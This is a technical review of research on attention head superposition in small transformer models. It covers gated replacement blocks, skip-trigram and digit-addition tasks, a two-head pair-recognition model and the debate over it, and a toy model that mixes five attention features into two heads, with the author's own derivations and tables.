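The gate then multiplies the head's ordinary attention weight. If $q$ is 1 for the token `4` and 0 for all others, while $k$ is 1 for `0` and 0 for all others, the gate opens only when `4` attends to `0`. The head can carry the rule `0` … `4` → `9` and contribute nothing for any other pair of tokens.

The gates alone don't stop heads from sharing. The training loss therefore has two parts, the squared difference between the outputs of the old and new blocks and a penalty on gates that several heads open for the same pair of positions:

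$$L = L_{\text{reconstruction}} + \alpha L_{0.6}, \qquad L_{0.6} = \left(\sum_h g_h^{0.6}\right)^{1/0.6}$$

Here the sum runs over the heads for one pair of positions. One fully open gate adds a penalty of 1. Two half-open gates let through the same total but add 1.59, and four quarter-open gates add 2.52. Training can therefore lower the penalty by moving a rule into a single head. It could also lower it without moving the rule, by making the gates tiny and the output weights huge. The researchers normalised the value and output weights to prevent this.

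The block that replaced the main model had eight heads, and $\alpha$ was 0.3. After 1,000 passes through the data, each of the five rules sat in one head, including the rule that had needed all four heads before. The researchers got the same result for their two smaller trained models and for two models whose weights they had set by hand to work like the illustration. Since there were only five rules, at least three of the eight heads must have encoded none. The researchers did not check whether these heads still helped to imitate the old block in some other way.

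The researchers chose the settings separately for each model, without a systematic search. The block learned no rules when the penalty was too high, and the sharing remained when it was too low. Either failure was easy to notice in the toy task because the researchers knew which rules the block should contain. In a language model they would not know the rules in advance, so a block with the wrong penalty could look just as convincing as one with the right one.

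The study also lacks a thorough comparison with an ordinary block of eight heads, or with a gated block trained without the penalty. This is a serious gap, because ordinary heads can also carry one rule each when there are enough of them. The result may be partly due to the gates, the penalty or the additional heads, and the published experiments can't separate their effects.

### Hidden units or a sparser equivalent

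The experiments support the claim that some larger layer with one head per rule produces the same output as the original four heads. They don't support the stronger claim that the four heads were a compressed version of such a layer and that the gated block recovered it.

The gated block starts from random weights and learns from the original block's inputs and outputs, so its training does not require it to compute those outputs in the same way. The researchers also tried starting from noisy copies of the original heads, hoping to stay closer to the original behaviour, but this removed the sharing less reliably. They did not closely study whether the two blocks' internal computations correspond.

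The method should also find one head per rule in one case where the original has no such heads. In this two-head algorithm, one head always proposes an answer and the other cancels it unless a `0` has occurred. Without a `0`, both heads read the current token, so an exact gated copy of the algorithm has two fully open gates for that pair of positions, for a penalty of 3.17. A block with one head per rule opens no gates without a `0` and one gate with it. Its output is the same and its penalty is lower, so training should favour it. This prediction comes from a calculation, not an experiment, and neither of the hand-set models in the study uses the cancelling algorithm. If it is right, finding one head per rule in the gated block is weak evidence of which algorithm the original used.

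The stronger reading would need evidence from inside the original block. For example, one could test whether each gated head matches a fixed combination of the original heads, and whether changing that combination affects only the corresponding rule. Without such a test, we can treat the gated block only as a compact description of what the layer does, though that may still be useful.

In January 2024, Anthropic was trying a similar approach on transformers, training a wide attention block to predict an attention layer's output under a sparsity penalty. The team called the work very early and was unsure what form the penalty should take. Two later methods for language models, Lorsa and multitoken transcoders, also replace attention layers with sparser substitutes.

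### Sharing that the gates would miss

The penalty only compares heads that move information between the same two positions. Mathwin and colleagues point out that it may therefore miss a computation in which two heads read different source tokens for the same destination. They suggest penalising other dimensions of the gates, but did not try this. All their models have a single layer, one dimension per token, no normalisation and no positional information. The gates are very simple because $q$ and $k$ are single numbers. The researchers expect more complex heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, to need wider gates.

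A reader's comment on the study adds two cases. One concerns heads in different layers, which the penalty never compares. The commenter argues that a model with two layers of $n$ heads would have to combine heads across layers if it had more than $n^2 + n$ skip-trigrams to learn. That threshold is the number of single heads and same-layer pairs, or 20 if each layer has four heads. The conclusion doesn't follow, since a layer can also use groups of three or more heads, which raises the limit to 30 in this example even with all-or-nothing attention. The cancelling algorithm can hold even more if its heads are wide enough. Sharing across layers may still occur for other reasons, and the authors accept in their reply that their method would not currently detect it.

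In the commenter's other case, a model has three tasks, each of which requires copying twice as many dimensions as one head can carry. Three heads are enough if heads 1 and 2 handle one task, heads 2 and 3 another, and heads 3 and 1 the last. With six heads, each task could have its own pair, so that every head handles only one task. But both arrangements open two gates per task, so the penalty is the same and doesn't favor separating the tasks. If anything, the penalty discourages using two heads for a task, even though no single head could do it alone.

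Derek Larson's *Expanding the Scope of Superposition* (2023) also discusses the idea that superposition might take several forms. Larson starts from neurons that respond to several unrelated signals and observes that research had concentrated on one type. Anthropic later listed the post among earlier discussions of attention superposition.

### Adding digits with 32 narrow heads

The skip-trigram models have one more rule than heads. Thaman, Rigg and colleagues (2023), in *Experiments in Superposition*, tried a much larger mismatch. For a research hackathon, they trained a one-layer attention-only transformer with 32 heads of width 2 to add six-digit numbers. They chose narrow heads because a two-dimensional head can't do much alone, which should make any cooperation easier to see.

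The model reads both numbers backwards, starting with the last digit, and writes the sum in the same order. For example, 1234 + 5678 = 6912 becomes 432100, 876500, 2196000, with zeros for padding. This order helps with carrying because the model can compute whether a digit needs a carried 1 from the previous digit of each number and the previous digit of the answer. After 1,000 passes through 25,000 training examples, it was right on about 98% of 2,000 test examples.

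The researchers then studied the first digit of the answer, which involves no carrying and depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. For each head, they zeroed all the others and recorded the logit of the right answer for each of the 100 possible pairs of digits. For any pair, some heads raised this logit and others lowered it, and the helpful heads differed from pair to pair. Thaman and colleagues conclude that the model stores the 100 pairs as features spread over combinations of heads.

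This goes further than the evidence, and the report's own conclusion is modest. Keeping one head at a time shows how much each head adds to the correct digit's logit, but the model's answer also depends on the logits of the other nine digits. The researchers did not report which groups of heads could be removed before each sum failed, so we can't tell from their maps how many heads a pair of digits needs.

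It is also doubtful that 100 pairs of digits are 100 features. A model that treated them as unrelated facts would need to store each one, but addition has a regular structure that a network can exploit. In one head, the researchers found that the ten digits lay roughly on a circle. A circle suits addition because rotating by one digit and then by another is the same as rotating by their sum, wrapping around after 9. This structure was much less clear in another head. If the heads use circles, the number of features could be far below 100, and the comparison with 32 heads would not be evidence for or against superposition.

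At least two heads must take part, however, and this follows from the task itself. The proof below is not in the hackathon report. It leaves out normalisation and holds the rest of the text fixed, including the current token. With a single head, the logit of a digit $c$ is

$$\ell_c = D_c + \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}\, V_c(t_j)}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $D_c$ is the contribution of the direct path, $s_j$ is the score for source $j$ and $V_c(t_j)$ is what the head would add to $c$ if it attended only to that source. Multiplying by the denominator, which is always positive, gives

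$$\ell_c \sum_j e^{s_j} = \sum_j e^{s_j}\left(D_c + V_c(t_j)\right)$$

Each term on the right depends on only one source. The difference between the logits of `0` and `5`, multiplied by the same denominator, is therefore $u(a) + w(b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two digits to add and $u$ includes the fixed terms. Since 0 + 0 and 5 + 5 both end in 0, correct predictions require $u(0) + w(0) > 0$ and $u(5) + w(5) > 0$. Since 0 + 5 and 5 + 0 both end in 5, they also require $u(0) + w(5) < 0$ and $u(5) + w(0) < 0$. Adding the first two inequalities gives $u(0) + u(5) + w(0) + w(5) > 0$, but adding the last two gives $u(0) + u(5) + w(0) + w(5) < 0$.

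So one head can't get all four sums right, no matter how wide it is. Two heads avoid this contradiction because each has its own denominator, and multiplying by both produces terms that depend on $a$ and $b$ together. This argument gives a minimum of two heads but doesn't determine how many of the 32 the trained model needs.

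## Recognising a pair of tokens with two heads

One head fails at adding digits because different pairs of digits can have the same answer. That obstacle is absent from the task in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, where every pair of tokens has its own answer. The model that Lauren Greenspan and Keith Wynroe trained on this task still uses two heads together to recognise each pair. A later exchange in the comments was about whether the model needed to do this and whether "superposition" was the right word for it.

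### Ten pairs and ten answers

The inputs are sequences of integers from 0 to 11. The read-off token `0` marks where the model must answer. The tokens `1` to `4` are signal tokens, and `5` to `11` are noise. A signal sequence ends in `0` and contains exactly two signal tokens, which may be the same token twice. Their order doesn't matter, so there are six mixed pairs and four repeated ones. Each of these ten pairs has its own answer. For example, the answer after "1 … 4 0" is `3`, and the answer after "3 … 3 0" is `7`. Because the answers are also integers, the tables below label each answer by its pair.

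In noise sequences, both the text and the next token are random draws from `5` to `11`, and there is no pattern to learn.

Unlike the OV-incoherent skip-trigrams, this task always has the same destination token, `0`, so Greenspan and Wynroe call it OV-coherent. They argue that it creates a different pressure towards sharing, because what a head should write after reading one signal token depends on the other signal token, which it may not be reading. They expect the same pressure whenever the right output is a nonlinear function of several source tokens.

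The main model has one layer with two heads of width 5, one-hot embeddings and unembeddings, and no normalisation. It solves the task with perfect accuracy.

### Opposite orders of preference

Each head ranks the four signal tokens and attends almost entirely to the highest-ranked one in the text. The first head's order is 2, 3, 4, 1, and the second head's is the reverse (1, 4, 3, 2). If the text contains two different signal tokens, the one that ranks higher for the first head ranks lower for the second, so each head attends to a different token.

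The ranking also gives information about tokens that a head doesn't read. If the first head attends to `3`, there can't be a `2` in the text, because the head would have attended to that instead. Its output for `3` can therefore leave out the answer to (2, 3). In general, each head raises the answers to all pairs that contain the token it reads, except those whose other token ranks higher in its order. A clean version of the two OV circuits looks like this:

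| Token the head reads | Answers the first head raises | Answers the second head raises |
|---|---|---|
| `1` | (1, 1) | (1, 1), (1, 2), (1, 3), (1, 4) |
| `2` | (2, 2), (2, 3), (2, 4), (1, 2) | (2, 2) |
| `3` | (3, 3), (3, 4), (1, 3) | (3, 3), (2, 3) |
| `4` | (4, 4), (1, 4) | (4, 4), (3, 4), (2, 4) |

Suppose each entry adds 5 to a logit, and the text is "3 … 4 0". The first head finds no `2`, so it reads `3` and adds 5 to the answers for (3, 3), (3, 4) and (1, 3). The second head finds no `1`, so it reads `4` and adds 5 to the answers for (4, 4), (3, 4) and (2, 4). Only the answer for (3, 4) is in both lists, so its logit is 10. Four other answers get 5 and the rest get 0, so the right answer has a probability of about 97%.

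This works for every pair. If the heads read two different tokens, only one pair contains both. If they read the same token, the first head's list covers partners that rank lower than that token and the second head's list covers partners that rank higher, so the only pair on both lists is the token with itself.

If we ablate the second head, three answers tie at 5 on the input "3 … 4 0". The first head alone gets only (1, 1) right, because it reads `1` only when there is no other signal token. The second head alone gets only (2, 2) right. So eight of the ten pairs are shared features, and the other two each need only one head. This count comes from the clean table, and a trained model might give a different one.

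The trained heads differ somewhat from the table. They also lower the logits of answers they can rule out, and each slightly raises a few extra answers. For instance, when the first head reads `1`, it slightly raises some answers to pairs without a `1`. This may compensate for the second head, which strongly suppresses those answers. On the sequence 7, 4, 10, 3, 0, the answer to (3, 4) is still the only one that both heads strongly raise.

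Neither head's output alone identifies that pair. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* makes the more general point that when several heads carry out one function, the regular structure may appear only in the sum of their outputs.

### One head with equal attention

A commenter on the post, evidently Lawrence Chan, argues that a single head could do all of this. The commenter links to Chan's essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* as their own.

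In Chan's solution, the head attends equally to the two signal tokens and ignores everything else. Each signal token raises the answers to all pairs that contain it, with a slightly larger increase for the pair that repeats it. The first four rows below are his OV table. The last row is the head's output after "3 … 4 0", which is the average of the rows for `3` and `4`.

| Source | 1,1 | 1,2 | 1,3 | 1,4 | 2,2 | 2,3 | 2,4 | 3,3 | 3,4 | 4,4 |
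|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `1` | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `2` | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `3` | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| `4` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| `3` and `4` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

The right answer gets 2, and the next-highest answers, (3, 3) and (4, 4), get 1.5. (Chan adds the two rows where the softmax would average them, so his figures are twice as large, at 4 and 3.) Multiplying the whole table by 10 increases the gap to 5 and the probability of the right answer to about 99%.

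The 3s are there for the repeated pairs. If they were 2s, "3 … 3 0" would produce a four-way tie. With the 3s, the right answer gets 3 and the next three get 2. Chan notes that the table isn't optimal, because it gives repeated pairs a larger lead even though each mixed pair occurs twice as often.

The task doesn't need the kind of nonlinearity that Greenspan and Wynroe had in mind. The right answer depends on both tokens, but a head can rank it first by adding a separate contribution from each.

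A small change to the task, which neither the post nor the comment considers, would make two heads necessary. If (1, 1) and (2, 2) both had the answer P and (1, 2) had the answer Q, these pairs would have the same pattern of answers as 0 + 0, 5 + 5 and 0 + 5 in the addition task. The proof given there would then rule out a single head here too.

Two heads with opposite orders can solve this variant. The first head reads `2` if there is one and otherwise `1`, and the second head does the reverse. Each head adds 5 to Q when it reads its top-ranked token. It reads the other token only when the top-ranked one is absent, and then it adds 10 to P. After "1 … 1 0" or "2 … 2 0", one head adds 10 to P and the other adds 5 to Q, so P wins. After "1 … 2 0", both heads read their top-ranked tokens, so Q wins by 10. Two heads with opposite orders can therefore do something that no single head can, but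 the original task doesn't require it.

### How narrow the single head can be

According to Greenspan and Wynroe, one head can solve the original task only if its width is at least 4. Their intuition is that a head of this width can store each signal token in a separate dimension. Chan agrees and argues that a rank-3 table can't even distinguish four input tokens.

Chan's own table needs a width of 4 because its rank is 4. But a head can distinguish four tokens if their vectors are all different, even if the vectors aren't linearly independent, so four different numbers on a line are enough. The following solution, which has a width of 2, is a check on the claim and does not come from the post or the comments.

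Give the tokens `1`, `2`, `3` and `4` the values 0, 1, 4 and 6. These numbers are useful because their ten pairwise sums, including each number added to itself, are all different: 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 12. For each signal token, the head sends the token's value in one dimension and a constant 1 in the other. With equal attention to both tokens, what arrives at the read-off position is $(x, 1)$, where $x$ is the mean of the two values. Every pair has its own mean $m$, and the output weights give its answer the logit

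$$2mx - m^2 = x^2 - (x - m)^2$$

The term $x^2$ is the same for all answers, so the top answer is the pair whose mean is closest to $x$. This is always the right pair, because its mean is exactly $x$.

For "3 … 4 0", $x = 5$ and the right answer gets $50 - 25 = 25$. The closest alternatives, (3, 3) with a mean of 4 and (4, 4) with a mean of 6, both get 24. If noise tokens absorb some of the attention and write nothing, both dimensions shrink by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change.

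The disadvantage is that the leads are small. Some means are only 0.5 apart, so the smallest lead is 0.25, while the largest logit is 36. A wider head can spread the tokens out. With a width of 3, three tokens can sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle and the fourth at its centre. With a width of 4, the tokens can sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. In each case one dimension carries the constant, and the same formula, with vectors in place of numbers, favours the pair whose midpoint is closest. If the outermost tokens are at distance 1 from the centre, the leads are:

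| Head width | Positions of the signal tokens | Smallest lead | Multiplier for a lead of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | on a line, spaced like 0, 1, 4, 6 | 0.03 | 180 |
| 3 | triangle and its centre | 0.25 | 20 |
| 4 | tetrahedron | 0.67 | 7.5 |

This may be why a width of 4 seemed necessary. It is unclear from the post whether the limit comes from training runs or only from the argument about separate dimensions. If narrower heads failed in training, the tiny leads are a plausible reason, since a network needs very large weights to turn them into confident predictions. However, the limit of 4 is wrong as a statement about what a single head can represent.

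A single head of width 1 fails in this model. It sends one number, and each answer's logit is that number times a fixed weight. Changing the number's size doesn't affect the ranking of the answers, and changing its sign only reverses the ranking. So at most two answers can ever come first, or three if the direct path raises the logit of one of them. With trainable embeddings this limit would disappear, because the current token is always `0` and the direct path could supply the fixed term $-m^2$ for each answer $m$, leaving the head to supply only $2mx$.

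In Anthropic's January 2024 updates, Brian Chen and Chris Olah describe the same kind of code for neurons. If a neuron takes the value 1, 2 or 3 for three features that never occur together, the output layer can recover which feature is present with $\text{softmax}(x,\ 3x - 3,\ 5x - 8)$. This is the formula above for $m = 1, 2, 3$, with $x - 1$ subtracted from every logit, which leaves the softmax unchanged.

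Chen and Olah found a code of this kind in a trained one-layer model. One neuron fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" of "diplomacy", and the model predicted words such as "was" after the pronouns and "acy" after the "m". They had trained the model to keep very few neurons active and replaced the residual stream with the neurons' output. Training can therefore find such codes under strong pressure, but this gives little evidence about whether an attention head would learn one.

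### The solutions that training found

One of the post's two authors, apparently Wynroe, replied to Chan much later. He agreed that a single head of width 4 or more has a simpler solution, which he said he had worked out on paper before training anything. But he added that two heads of width 1 also solve the task perfectly, and he thinks this case is less trivial and does depend on the preference orders. He also said that even when both heads have a width of 4 or more, training tends to produce the shared scheme rather than the simple one. The post showed heads of width 5 because their plots were easier to read.

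At width 1 the model has to share the work, since one such head can't rank enough answers first. Opposite preference orders are not the only way to do it, though. Two heads of width 1 could both attend equally to the signal tokens, with one sending the mean $x$ and the other sending the constant 1. Together they would compute exactly what the single head of width 2 computes. (Two narrow heads with the same attention pattern always amount to one wider head.)

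In Greenspan and Wynroe's models, opposite orders were overwhelmingly more common, but some models instead learned "split attention", in which both heads attend to the same tokens to varying degrees. They saw this only at widths below 3 and found it much harder to interpret. It isn't known whether those models used anything like the mean.

The result for wide heads is more surprising, because the model splits the computation between two heads even though one would be enough. Chan suggests that this is partly because each head's width limits the rank of its 4 × 10 table to 5, which encourages an even split. But a table with four rows never has a rank above 4, so a width of 5 doesn't restrict it and can't explain the split for the signal tokens.

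The size of the weights may be a better explanation. Suppose that no entry in either head's table can be below 0 or above 5. With opposite orders, the right answer always leads by 5. If both heads attend equally to the two signal tokens, we can add their tables together and get one table with entries from 0 to 10. Let $T(b, p)$ be the entry for the token $b$ and the answer to the pair $p$, and let $L$ be the smallest lead. After a text with $a$ and $b$, the answer to $ab$ must beat the answer to $aa$, and after a text with $a$ twice, the reverse must hold:

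$$T(a, ab) + T(b, ab) \ge T(a, aa) + T(b, aa) + 2L$$
$$T(a, aa) \ge T(a, ab) + L$$

Adding these inequalities gives $T(b, ab) \ge T(b, aa) + 3L$. After a text that contains $b$ twice, we also need $T(b, bb) \ge T(b, ab) + L$, so $T(b, bb)$ exceeds $T(b, aa)$ by at least $4L$. The entries differ by at most 10, so $L$ is at most 2.5.

Opposite orders therefore give twice the lead for the same maximum weight. Training that penalises large weights, or stops before the weights have grown very large, could therefore favour opposite orders. This calculation is not in the post or the comments, and it only suggests a cause. One could test it by training the same model with different weight penalties and counting how often each scheme appears.

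The hand-built solutions show only what an architecture can compute, and a trained network may work differently. A trained network may also use two heads for a task that one could do, so finding two heads at work doesn't show that the task needs both. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* proves that solutions can vary very widely in another synthetic task, which involves correctly nested brackets of limited depth. There, the attention pattern of a single layer can be almost random while the network as a whole still works.

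### The disagreement about superposition

Chan's objection to the word "superposition" follows from the one-head solution. Superposition in the strict sense requires more features than dimensions, but the model's four signal tokens fit into a single head of width 5. The post seemed to infer superposition from having more skip-trigrams than heads, and Chan points out that examples are easy to construct by this standard. He doesn't think the heads are truly polysemantic either, and describes each as representing half a feature.

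In his reply, Wynroe conceded most of this. He said the post had been sloppy about the concept, and that polysemanticity, distributed computation and interference are not enough for "true" superposition. He was also much less impressed with the work in retrospect.

The narrow models are a less clear case. Greenspan and Wynroe had already suggested separating "hierarchical" superposition, meaning the preference orders, from "bottleneck" superposition, in which a head has too few dimensions for its tokens. The solution of width 2 puts four tokens into two dimensions, so it meets the strict definition by count alone. But it is quite unlike the usual picture of sparse features in nearly orthogonal directions. The vectors (4, 1) and (6, 1) point almost the same way, and every signal sequence contains exactly two signal tokens, so signal tokens can't be made rarer without changing the task. Greenspan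 and Wynroe did not vary how often the signal tokens occurred or how much they mattered, so we can't tell from their experiments whether sparsity affects the choice of algorithm.

Wynroe still thought two observations were interesting. A head's output can convey something about the whole text, because its attention to one token implies that others are absent. Also, in almost all of the tests, the two heads ranked the important tokens in opposite orders. He expects some version of this in language models, which often need information from many places in a text at once. The post proposes looking for it by searching for pairs of heads that give high scores to the same tokens but rank them in opposite orders.

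## Five attention features compressed into two heads

In the models so far, researchers had to work out after training which features the heads had learned. In January 2024, Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Conerly of Anthropic described a model in which they chose the features themselves. They generated data with five attention heads, treated each head as one true attentional feature, and trained a model to do the same job with two heads. They call the resulting geometry "strongly reminiscent" of that in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their note is a few paragraphs long, and Anthropic asks readers to treat it like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

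### Mixing patterns and OV circuits

Each feature has an OV matrix $W_i$ with random entries, which stays the same throughout the experiment. For every training example, the researchers fill the residual stream of several tokens with random numbers and draw a new random attention pattern $A_i$ for each feature. Both the OV matrices and the patterns are highly sparse, meaning that most of their entries are zero. Let $X$ be the residual stream with one row per token, so that the OV matrix now stands on the right. Feature $i$ contributes $A_i X W_i$, and the target output is

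$$Y = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{5} A_i X W_i\Big)$$

The model gets the five patterns and the five OV matrices as they are, and can only mix them. It learns a matrix $M$ with two rows, one per head, and five columns, one per feature. The same row determines both the pattern and the OV circuit of a head:

$$P_h = \sum_i M_{hi} A_i, \qquad V_h = \sum_j M_{hj} W_j$$

The model adds the outputs of the two heads and applies a ReLU. Training minimises the squared difference between the result and $Y$. The only trainable parameters are the ten numbers in $M$.

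If we substitute the two mixtures into the heads' total output, we get

$$\sum_{h} P_h X V_h = \sum_{i,j} \Big(\sum_h M_{hi} M_{hj}\Big) A_i X W_j = \sum_{i,j} (M^{T}M)_{ij}\, A_i X W_j$$

The terms with $i = j$ are the features themselves. The others move one feature's information along another feature's pattern. Suppose feature 1 fetches a name from the start of the sentence, and feature 2 fetches a verb tense from the previous word. Then $A_1 X W_2$ fetches a tense from the start of the sentence, which neither feature does. The model would be exact if $M^{T}M$ were the 5 × 5 identity matrix, but the identity has rank 5 and $M^{T}M$ has rank at most 2, so some features must be missing or interfere with each other.

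### The storage model from 2022

A product of the same form appears in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where Elhage and colleagues study how a network stores features. Their network compresses a list $x$ of feature values into fewer numbers with a matrix $W$, then expands them with the transpose of that matrix:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}W x + b)$$

Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Column $W_i$ is the direction in which the network stores feature $i$. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction, with more weight on the more important features.

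When features are very sparse, there is rarely more than one active at a time. If the active feature has the value 1, all features are equally important and the bias $b$ is zero, the loss becomes

$$L = \sum_i \left(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} \text{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)^2$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap more. In a linear network, both positive and negative overlaps increase the second sum, and storing more features than dimensions never helps. With a ReLU, negative overlaps don't increase that sum in this case, because they only produce negative outputs for features that should be zero, and the ReLU sets those outputs to zero.

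In the experiment with five features and two dimensions, the network stored the four most important features as two opposite pairs at 80% sparsity, and all five as a pentagon at 90%. The arrangement can change suddenly. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature of a regular pentagon rare enough, the best solution dropped it and put the other four into opposite pairs. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features formed many small groups, including triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Networks can also compute with features stored this way. One with 40 neurons learned to take the absolute values of more than 40 sparse features.

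Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced several of these results. Later work, such as *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), has used the model from *Toy Models of Superposition* to test other methods, because its correct decomposition is known. Elhage and colleagues were fairly confident that superposition occurs in real networks, but much less confident about the geometry. They thought there was a good chance that the neat shapes were partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

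### Interference in a pentagon

Anthropic's 2024 note shows the five columns of $M$ in a scatter plot and calls their geometry "striking", but the text does not name a shape or give coordinates, sparsity levels or losses. A regular pentagon is the natural arrangement to analyze because five equally important and equally sparse features formed one in a 2022 toy model.

Let the columns of $M$ have length 1 and point in directions 72° apart. Neighbouring columns then have an overlap of $\cos 72° = 0.309$, and the others have an overlap of $\cos 144° = -0.809$. Suppose that only feature 1 is active at some destination, and that each OV matrix would write 10 to its own output entry from the token that feature 1 attends to. The model's output is:

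| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Entry 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with feature 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| Before the ReLU | 10 | 3.09 | −8.09 | −8.09 | 3.09 |
| After the ReLU | 10 | 3.09 | 0 | 0 | 3.09 |
| Target | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU removes the two large errors and leaves the two small ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a lower bound on the total squared overlap between directions. For $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the total is at least $d(d-m)/m$, which is 7.5 for five directions in two dimensions. The pentagon reaches this minimum, but so do other arrangements. Its advantage is that 6.55 of the 7.5 comes from negative overlaps, which the ReLU removes, leaving only 0.95 from positive ones.

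The attention model has the same loss as the storage model under these conditions, up to a constant factor. It lets us compare the pentagon with simpler arrangements:

| Columns of $M$ | Loss with the ReLU | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Two features at right angles, three dropped | 3 | 3 |
| Two opposite pairs, one feature dropped | 1 | 5 |
| Pentagon of length 1 | 0.95 | 7.5 |
| Pentagon of length 0.92 | 0.80 | 5.5 |

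Slightly shrinking the pentagon helps because it reduces the interference more than it harms the features. The storage model could also use a negative bias to cut off the small positive overlaps, but the description of the attention model doesn't include a bias.

This compression works only if features are rarely active together. If feature 3 attends to another token from the same destination, and that token's values are equally large, it adds −8.09 to entry 1, reducing the output there from 10 to 1.91. If all five features are equally active, their contributions cancel and the output is zero. Shi and colleagues give the same example with three directions 120° apart, where a ReLU can recover a feature perfectly if it is the only one active, but can recover nothing if all three are equally active. In the 2022 experiment that produced a regular pentagon, each feature was active 5% of the time.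 At that rate, an active feature is the only one active 81% of the time. At 1%, this rises to 96%.

The calculation also assumes that the OV matrices would write positive values. If $W_3$ would write −10 instead of 10, the overlap of −0.809 turns this into +8.09, which passes through the ReLU. When positive and negative values are equally common, the ReLU removes half of every error regardless of the overlap's sign, so the losses are half of those in the right-hand column. No arrangement can go below 3 in that column, because at most two of the five eigenvalues of $M^{T}M$ are nonzero and each zero eigenvalue adds 1 to the loss. Storing more than two features would therefore have no benefit, at least while they are active one at a time. The note says only that the residual stream contained random numbers. If these were negative as often as positive, the geometry needs another explanation.

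### Why dense OV matrices remove the effect

Jermyn, Olah and Conerly report that sparse OV matrices were important. With dense ones, they tended not to see signs of superposition. They don't explain why, but the formula suggests a reason.

In the storage model each feature has its own output, so interference can land on an inactive feature without changing the active one. Sparse OV matrices achieve roughly the same thing, since two of them seldom write to the same entry. Dense OV matrices all write to the same entries. In the extreme case where all five would write 10 to one entry, the pentagon gives

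$$10 + 3.09 - 8.09 - 8.09 + 3.09 = 0$$

when the answer should be 10. The negative overlaps, which were free before, now cancel the correct output. The ReLU can't undo this, because it only sees the sum. With random entries the cancellation is usually incomplete, but the errors still fall on outputs that carry the signal.

Sparse patterns therefore make it less likely that several features are active at one destination, while sparse OV matrices keep the features' outputs separate. It is unclear what OV sparsity means in a language model. Elhage and colleagues point out that the axes of the residual stream have no special meaning, and a matrix that is sparse along one set of axes is usually dense along another. The closest equivalent may be that later neurons each read the output of only one or a few features.

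### Rotating the heads

The model's output depends on $M$ only through $M^{T}M$. If we multiply $M$ by a rotation $R$, each new head is a mixture of the two old ones, but

$$(RM)^{T}(RM) = M^{T}R^{T}R\,M = M^{T}M$$

so the output stays the same for every input. Elhage and colleagues make this argument about $W$ in the storage model. For attention it has an awkward consequence, because the division of work between heads can change completely while the model's behaviour doesn't change at all.

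The diagonal entry of $M^{T}M$ for feature $i$ is $M_{1i}^2 + M_{2i}^2$, so we can calculate how much of each feature comes from head 1. For the pentagon, a rotation by 45° changes these shares as follows:

| Feature | Direction | Share from head 1 | Direction after rotation | Share from head 1 after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 100% | 45° | 50% |
| 2 | 72° | 10% | 117° | 21% |
| 3 | 144° | 65% | 189° | 98% |
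| 4 | 216° | 65% | 261° | 2% |
| 5 | 288° | 10% | 333° | 79% |

Ablating head 1 removes most of feature 4 in the first version and almost none of it in the second. Nothing about the model's behaviour makes one version more correct than the other. Training could end at either, depending on the initial values of $M$.

A feature uses a single head only if its column lies on one of the axes, at 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. No two directions in the pentagon differ by a multiple of 90°, so at most one can lie on an axis. However we rotate the pentagon, at least four features therefore use both heads, and usually all five do.

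This is due to the pentagon rather than to superposition in general. Two pairs of opposite directions, set at right angles to each other, fit four features into two heads, and a suitable rotation puts all four on the axes. Each feature then needs only one head, as in one version of the countries example. Conversely, two features at right angles both use both heads after most rotations, but Shi and colleagues don't count that as superposition. Their definition requires that the features' directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover all the features to a given accuracy. Rotating the heads does not change the overlap.

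A real attention layer doesn't have this freedom because each head applies its own softmax, so replacing two heads with rotated mixtures generally changes the output. The number of heads that a feature uses is therefore a property of the layer. When something in the architecture makes the axes of a representation special, Elhage and colleagues call them a privileged basis. In the mixing model, nothing acts on one head separately from the other, so the heads are an arbitrary choice of axes.

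### What the researchers supplied

This model resembles the storage model partly because of how it is constructed. Both models multiply a small matrix by its own transpose, apply a ReLU and minimise squared error on sparse data, so we should expect similar geometry once the two kinds of sparsity are in place. If the model had used one matrix to mix the patterns and another to mix the OV circuits, the product would not have this symmetric form.

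The researchers also supplied the features and their patterns. An ordinary head computes its pattern from the tokens with a QK circuit, but the toy model skips this step. It doesn't have to learn a QK circuit that attends in five different ways, and the rank of its OV circuits is limited only by the width of the residual stream. The model's only scarce resource is the number of heads. Having more features than heads therefore means having more features than dimensions in the space where $M$ places them, whereas in a language model these are different conditions.

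Linear mixing also permits negative attention. In the first version of the pentagon, head 1 has the pattern

$$P_1 = A_1 + 0.309A_2 - 0.809A_3 - 0.809A_4 + 0.309A_5$$

which gives negative weights to the tokens that features 3 and 4 attend to. A softmax can't produce such a pattern, since its weights are always positive.

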